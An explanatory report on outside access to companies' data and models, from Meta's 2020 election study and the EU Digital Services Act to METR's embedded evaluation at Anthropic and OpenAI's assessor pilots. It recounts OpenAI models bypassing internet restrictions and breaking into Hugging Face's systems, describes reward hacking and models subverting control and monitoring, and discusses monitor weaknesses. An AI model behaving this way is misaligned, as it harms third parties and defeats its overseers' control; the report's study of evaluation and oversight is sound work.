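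The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Changing people's feeds did not reduce polarisation, and removing reshared posts reduced their political knowledge. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed and reported on the project as its independent rapporteur. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the project "independence by permission" and thought it should not be a model for future ones. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Wagner, gives several reasons.

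Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics test new features that might improve the platform. The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that some network data would have been possible, since another team was already using it. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more.

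Meta also guided the order of the work. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which were the quickest to analyse and which they expected to be the least likely to find large effects. Many early headlines therefore suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of US politics, when at least a dozen papers were still unfinished. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, issued a statement that Wagner thought went beyond the evidence. The academics could delay the statement until the papers were published, but could not block it.

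The researchers replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs*. Wagner and several of the researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Their statements are a good answer to any suggestion that Meta dictated the results, but they don't address Wagner's main objection, about what researchers could study and what they never knew to request. Some participants shared that objection, and Times Higher Education reported that they too warned against using the arrangement as a model.

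*Reply to González-Bailón et al* also criticises the researchers' reliance on Meta's own classifiers and categories, and Meta's use of "break glass" measures, which were emergency changes to the platform. If a company changes its usual feed during an experiment, researchers are comparing their alternative with a feed that users would not normally see.

### A legal right to data in the European Union

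The European Union's Digital Services Act makes sharing data with researchers a legal duty rather than the company's choice. Article 40(4) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. This is close to what King and Persily asked for in 2020.

National regulators vet the researchers. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base then decides. For Facebook, that is Ireland's media regulator.

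The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, and it must suggest an alternative. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that the company can object only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them could create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. The regulator decides whether the objection is justified. Under Social Science One's rules, Facebook could refuse on broader grounds, and nobody could overrule it.

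Researchers could start using this procedure only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. In March 2026 the Open Data Institute and the Data Transfer Initiative, two non-profits, brought researchers, regulators and companies together to discuss how access to platform data was working. Researchers said their new rights fell short of what rigorous research required. One had tried to get data using the data catalogues that platforms publish under Article 40, and found that the data lacked information anyone could see on the platform. Companies tended to treat requests as a cost or a legal risk and demanded a lot of justification, which small institutions struggled to provide.

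These are early impressions from one workshop, and they do not show how many requests succeeded. The missing information still suggests that a legal duty to share does not guarantee complete data. As in 2021, a researcher noticed the gap only by comparing the data with public information.

The EU can impose penalties, which Social Science One could not. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. A different paragraph of Article 40 covers that access.

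### A proposal for independent mediation in AI

Harrington and Vermeulen, whose report the Mozilla Foundation supported, want a similar arrangement for AI models. They found that developers themselves chose which researchers got special access and for which topics, which let developers favour work that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat. OpenAI acknowledged, for instance, that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Other researchers had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped in getting access.

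Under the proposal, an independent body would choose and vet the researchers, before and after a model's release. It would distribute subsidised use of the models and authorise deeper access through a research interface, a sandbox or a system that runs researchers' queries. Researchers could get continuing access to monitor a model, instead of applying again for each project. The body might be part of an existing public institution, such as a national AI safety institute, or the industry could fund it.

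Harrington and Vermeulen describe a weaker version, from Percy Liang and co-authors at Stanford, in which a review board recommends proposals and the developer makes the final decision. They doubt a voluntary scheme would be enough, because some developers had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release. They therefore suggest a law modelled on Article 40(4) may be necessary. The experience with Facebook supports them, since Social Science One had an independent selection process and 83 approved scholars but could not make the company deliver the data.

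The security objection in Article 40 could become a much bigger loophole if lawmakers copied it for AI. A platform can often remove or blur sensitive details before sharing data, but an AI developer could argue that any access to activations endangers the weights, and would often be partly right. The regulator would need enough technical expertise to tell a real danger from an excuse and to require a safer method, such as running the experiment on the developer's own server. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that access to a model's internals may not be feasible because it would reveal so much proprietary information.

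Records of how people use chatbots would raise a more serious version of the privacy problem with Facebook's data, because many Facebook posts are public, whereas people expect their chatbot conversations to remain private. Harrington and Vermeulen would allow research on these records only under strict controls. They also suggest that users could donate their own conversations, which would let researchers check the data the company supplies.

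They also warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the one its customers use. A researcher who only sends prompts could test both versions and compare the answers, as Giglietto compared two sets of figures from Facebook, but a researcher who studies activations has no public version to compare them with. Attestation, which OpenMined used to show evaluators what software was running, could in principle prove that researchers and customers were using the same weights, if the company also applied it to the public service.

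## METR's access inside Anthropic

Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that AI developers would open up enough without a law to compel them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since opened up considerably on a voluntary basis. In October 2026 it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, were getting access to its systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove evidence from them. In November METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

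### From reading reports to working inside

METR started by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other unpublished material, and both organisations revised their texts during the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

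In a more critical review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. For example, even if 18% of all staff thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

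On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the unpublished material that METR saw. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out of its own report.

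A company chooses what goes into its risk reports, so a reviewer who only reads them can easily miss what the company has missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR reported that the test found previously unknown weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. All four gave METR more direct access to unpublished information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations.

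Other evaluators also wanted to work inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff might have been using the model for months, and it could already have done harm. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument. But the argument is sound, because an outsider cannot tell from a finished model whether anyone monitored the earlier versions.

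### The September pledge and the White House Accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever its competitors did. He wanted every frontier AI company to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considered this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

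METR had already been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The pledge therefore, in part, made an existing practice more formal.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It mainly covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

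In the Accord, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is much looser than Amodei's pledge, since a company could hire an auditor and show it very little. The Accord may have made it harder for a company to refuse outside evaluation altogether, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave METR so much access.

### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and have company computers and a place to work. Like Flowminder's analysts at Ncell, they work on the host company's systems and publish their conclusions but not its records.

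Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the study that began in August, METR's team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. That is about nine times as much work as the March pilot, but still little for judging a company's whole research operation.

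METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot block them, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it has what it describes as a narrow right to redact them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this right as authority to require the removal of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it keeps some evidence secret because the evidence could help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power the company uses in training. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf.

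Anthropic's independence rules bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies do give it access and free use of their models. In the study that began in August, METR used the models mostly for data analysis. The free use is a small benefit that METR could pay for itself, but it has no substitute for the access, so in practice it depends on Anthropic to do this kind of work.

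Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI also agreed to narrower terms with its outside assessors a month later.

Accenture's position is also different because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic expects that the two companies will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. A firm of its size may not depend on a single client, but it could still lose business over a critical report.

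Anthropic acknowledged the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. Social Science One had pooled funding, but its scholars did not get their data any sooner, so independent funding solves only part of the problem.

### Why METR's staff are not like bank examiners

Amodei's essay cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank alongside its employees. In October, Anthropic also likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Examiners and embedded evaluators have very different powers, but their daily work may well be similar. An embedded evaluator, like an examiner who spends months in a bank, can read routine documents, question staff and notice problems between formal reports.

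| | METR at Anthropic | Examiners in a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The company's agreement | Federal law |
| If the company refuses to answer | METR can report the refusal | The regulator can require an answer, if necessary under oath |
| If they find a serious problem | METR can publish it, subject to redactions | The regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove managers |
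| Who sees their reports | The public, apart from the redacted passages | Mainly the bank and its regulators |

Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. The main consequence for Anthropic would be damage to its reputation, since Amodei made the promise publicly and presented it as an example to competitors. But concern for reputation restrains a company less when it is under financial pressure or expects a very damaging report, which is when the public would most need an evaluator.

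Bank examiners can work in secret because the regulator can act on their findings without convincing anyone outside. METR has no power to order anything, so it has to persuade Anthropic, the public or lawmakers. If Anthropic redacts METR's best evidence, METR becomes less persuasive.

Soon after the pledge, the newsletter writer SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest.

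The argument about authority is correct, and the October terms do not resolve it. The argument about independence is harder to judge. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, which would be surprising if its conclusions depended on friendship. Social ties could still affect which questions METR asks, and outsiders would not notice the ones it left out. SE Gyges goes further and writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems unfair, because the arrangement has exposed faults in Anthropic's own reports, but it would be fair if Anthropic used METR's presence as a reason to oppose a legal regulator.

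Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. One part dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with important responsibilities pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low.

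METR published its review of that part on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. METR's agreement is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. The rating could be right for July's models but wrong for the following spring's, even if nothing else changed.

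METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable a view, and could not have discovered this without METR.

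### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

On 5 November METR published the results of the study it had begun in August. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addresses whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, a company's models could become dangerous sooner than its past progress would suggest, leaving less time to prepare.

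Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

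| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier speed, Anthropic would have made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The figure for all developers is lower, and Bot Mutiny recounts two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and the estimate of 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do.

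METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the speed doubled and the effects simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the other factors alone to 1.2 times.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That fairly summarizes METR's central estimate, but it leaves out that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and that the true figure may be closer to 1.3 times.

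A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shown METR a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data.

### What readers can check

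Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November reports. That right seems much broader than the narrow redactions announced in October. The work began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. It is unclear whether the new terms would have left more of the evidence in the reports.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it did so. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without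 revealing what they covered.

Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly where, whereas researchers using Facebook's dataset went more than a year without knowing this. Readers still cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. But the redactions could also hide something embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which is the case.

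*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an idea of how much a public version can leave out by comparing what Anthropic wrote about its own research speed in the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

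METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public statement was accurate in that it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5 and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. This would probably have stayed private without METR's access.

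Readers can partly check METR's benchmark estimate against a separate index that the research group Epoch AI publishes for many companies' models. Public scores over the next year will also show whether progress continues at the faster rate. They will not show how much of that progress is due to AI, so METR's figure of 80% is almost impossible to check from outside, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement for it.

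METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It published the mistake in Anthropic's survey, called the evidence on misalignment inadequate, and disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. But this shows only that METR is willing to disagree, not that it interprets difficult evidence correctly. Huo (2026) reports questions about the state of the science as well as evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

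METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about them. Publishing the evidence would have let other experts propose better interpretations or find mistakes, though it would not have settled which interpretation was right. A second evaluator with the same access could do some of this without making the evidence public, provided it reached its conclusions before seeing METR's and had the same right to disclose redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access, so none of them seems able to do this yet.

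Even with a second evaluator, Anthropic would still decide what to redact, although it benefits from the redactions. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, a regulator judges whether a company's objection to sharing data is justified. A neutral expert who could see the full report might at least rule on disputed passages, and could let Anthropic withhold technical details while requiring it to publish the evidence of risk.

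## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

METR also worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The published terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has, but two of them got the right to tell the public how OpenAI limited their work.

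### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

During internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what hampered the investigation and counts it as the second embedded assessment at a frontier developer, after METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March.

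The investigators could not query the model involved, so they had to look for the reasons for its behaviour in records of the incident, which show only what it did on one occasion. With access to the model, they could have recreated the situation, changed one detail and seen whether the behaviour changed. For example, to test whether it made a difference to the model's behaviour that Hugging Face's systems were real, they could have run it 100 times with clear signs that a real company owned the systems and 100 times without them. If it had broken in about 60 times in each set, the signs would have made little difference.

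They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which normally record which machines connected to which outside systems, and when. Investigators who depend on the company for this information cannot easily check whether its account of an incident is complete.

The investigators had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If an agent overlooks one important action in ten, it will find all 20 steps of a break-in only about 12% of the time. People can check what the agents report much more easily than they can find what the agents missed.

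Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who already have an access agreement and know a company's systems can investigate an incident faster. Both points are reasons to have evaluators in place before something goes wrong.

### From the pledge to the agreements

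Altman made his promise on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the promise followed a similar commitment from Anthropic and the alarm over Hugging Face.

Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two terms they rest on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it has to state the remaining risk. "The model did not get round its internet restrictions in 10,000 test runs" is specific enough to be a safety claim, while "The model is safe" is too vague. An assessor would still ask how closely the test runs resembled real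 use.

OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether the evidence supported its safety cases and whether its teams had kept to the conditions in them. The principles, which OpenAI set out within ten days of the pledge, also limited publication by giving developers time to fix problems first and letting them request redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four assessors on 16 November.

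| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
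| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect bad behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR can set its own priorities and do its own experiments, but only within the chosen training run. If a different run produced the worst behaviour, METR's first assessment would not cover it. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

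Researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

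This is still a notable step in access. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and Goodfire will now use them at OpenAI. But of the four assessors, Goodfire has the deepest access to the models and the least responsibility for informing the public. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer while giving outsiders little evidence that they are safer.

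OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord asked for so little. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he suspects the company of retreating from that pledge.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the most detailed account of the conditions of its agreement. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

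Each member of the embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to keep out someone about to join a competitor. But it could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason was behind a rejection.

Transluce's team can read raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. This helps Transluce judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the grader checks only the last line of a program's output, then writes a program that prints only the right last line. A test that checks only the output would pass the model, but someone reading the reasoning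 could see that it had cheated.

Transluce will review only selected tests. If OpenAI had 50 alignment tests and five were badly flawed, a random draw of ten would have a 69% chance of including at least one flawed test. If OpenAI chose the ten, Transluce might see none of the flawed tests, even if nobody meant to hide anything, because people tend to show outsiders their best work. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models, which gives it a partial check.

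The team can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders still have to know what to ask for, a weakness Michael Wagner also saw in Meta's election study.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This allows for broad redactions because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Unlike Transluce, Social Science One's scholars did not have to show their work to the company at all, so Facebook did not review their papers.

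The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also internal. If Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived its testers, it would have to leave this out of the public report. The public would learn nothing about the period before a model's release, when outside warnings might be most useful.

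The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This is a real safeguard because people outside OpenAI's management will see material the public cannot. However, the safeguard depends on the committee's willingness to act, which outsiders may be unable to judge.

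Transluce writes that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but has not yet settled the details with OpenAI.

### The four claims Apollo wants to test

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger assessment, in which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six worked full time, they would put in two person-years, about four times what METR put into its study of Anthropic's research speed.

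The team is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
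- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Training can accidentally reward subversion. Suppose a model earns a point whenever its program passes a set of checks, and it disables the software that stops it from editing those checks. If the grader still awards the point, training makes the model more likely to do this again. Apollo can look for such cases in training data and checkpoints. It has reason to look because it and OpenAI previously found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

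No sample of records can prove the claim that there were no attempts during internal use, though one clear attempt would refute it. If Apollo examined 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. A million sessions could still include nearly 1,000 attempts. Apollo could also miss some attempts in the sessions it examined.

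The evidence for the other claims partly depends on the last one. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, a large collection of innocent-looking transcripts is much less reassuring.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is good but hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

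### What employees tell the assessors

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Before publishing a finding from these conversations, Apollo must also establish it independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI. An attestation here is a statement by the company, not a chip's signed report.

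Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for nine days. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it has established the fact itself and does not need an attestation from OpenAI. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish the engineer's account.

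The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember events, repeat rumours or misunderstand systems that other teams run, and a formal confirmation from the company is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But some important facts leave no record. If a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting and nobody took notes, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's agreement.

If Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI also learns that someone has disclosed the information. If only three people knew about the monitor, the company could probably guess who it was. Apollo might protect an employee by not asking, but it would then leave the information out of its report.

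### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Talking to employees and reading their messages helps assessors find out what they have overlooked. Many Slack channels will contain personal matters or unrelated trade secrets, so a company has legitimate reasons not to open them all, but it could open those used by the teams under assessment.

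OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The practice is new, and starting with limited pilots is a reasonable way to learn. But assessors already had proposals to draw on. Apollo had published its principles in September, and Transluce was using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard to document its working conditions. The lack of an industry standard also doesn't explain why the agreements differ from Altman's pledge, which had set a fairly clear standard.

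Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also recommend that developers give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request. The table compares some of their recommendations with the two pilots whose terms are best known.

| | Charnock and colleagues | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
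| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks | Four months |
| Public reports | At least one every quarter | One from the pilot | Two |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records | Selected models, records and staff |
| Redactions | A narrow right for sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

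Mowshowitz was glad that credible organisations were doing valuable work at OpenAI, which had let them in voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements did not meet the pledge. Both judgements seem right. The pilots' usefulness will depend partly on how OpenAI interprets words such as "selected".

A dispute over this began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

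It is too early to say who is right, but Meinke's description seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Access to one part of one model's training might be enough to look for rewards for subversion there, but it would reveal little about how OpenAI's staff use other models or whether anyone would notice if those models misbehaved. Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that evaluations with too little access, too few resources or too little influence on decisions "may not amount to much".

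The complaint also shows why it helps to let assessors report limits on their access. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so outsiders learned of the disagreement while there was still time to change the scope. Without that agreement, they might have learned of it only from a thin final report, or not at all.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

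On 9 October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

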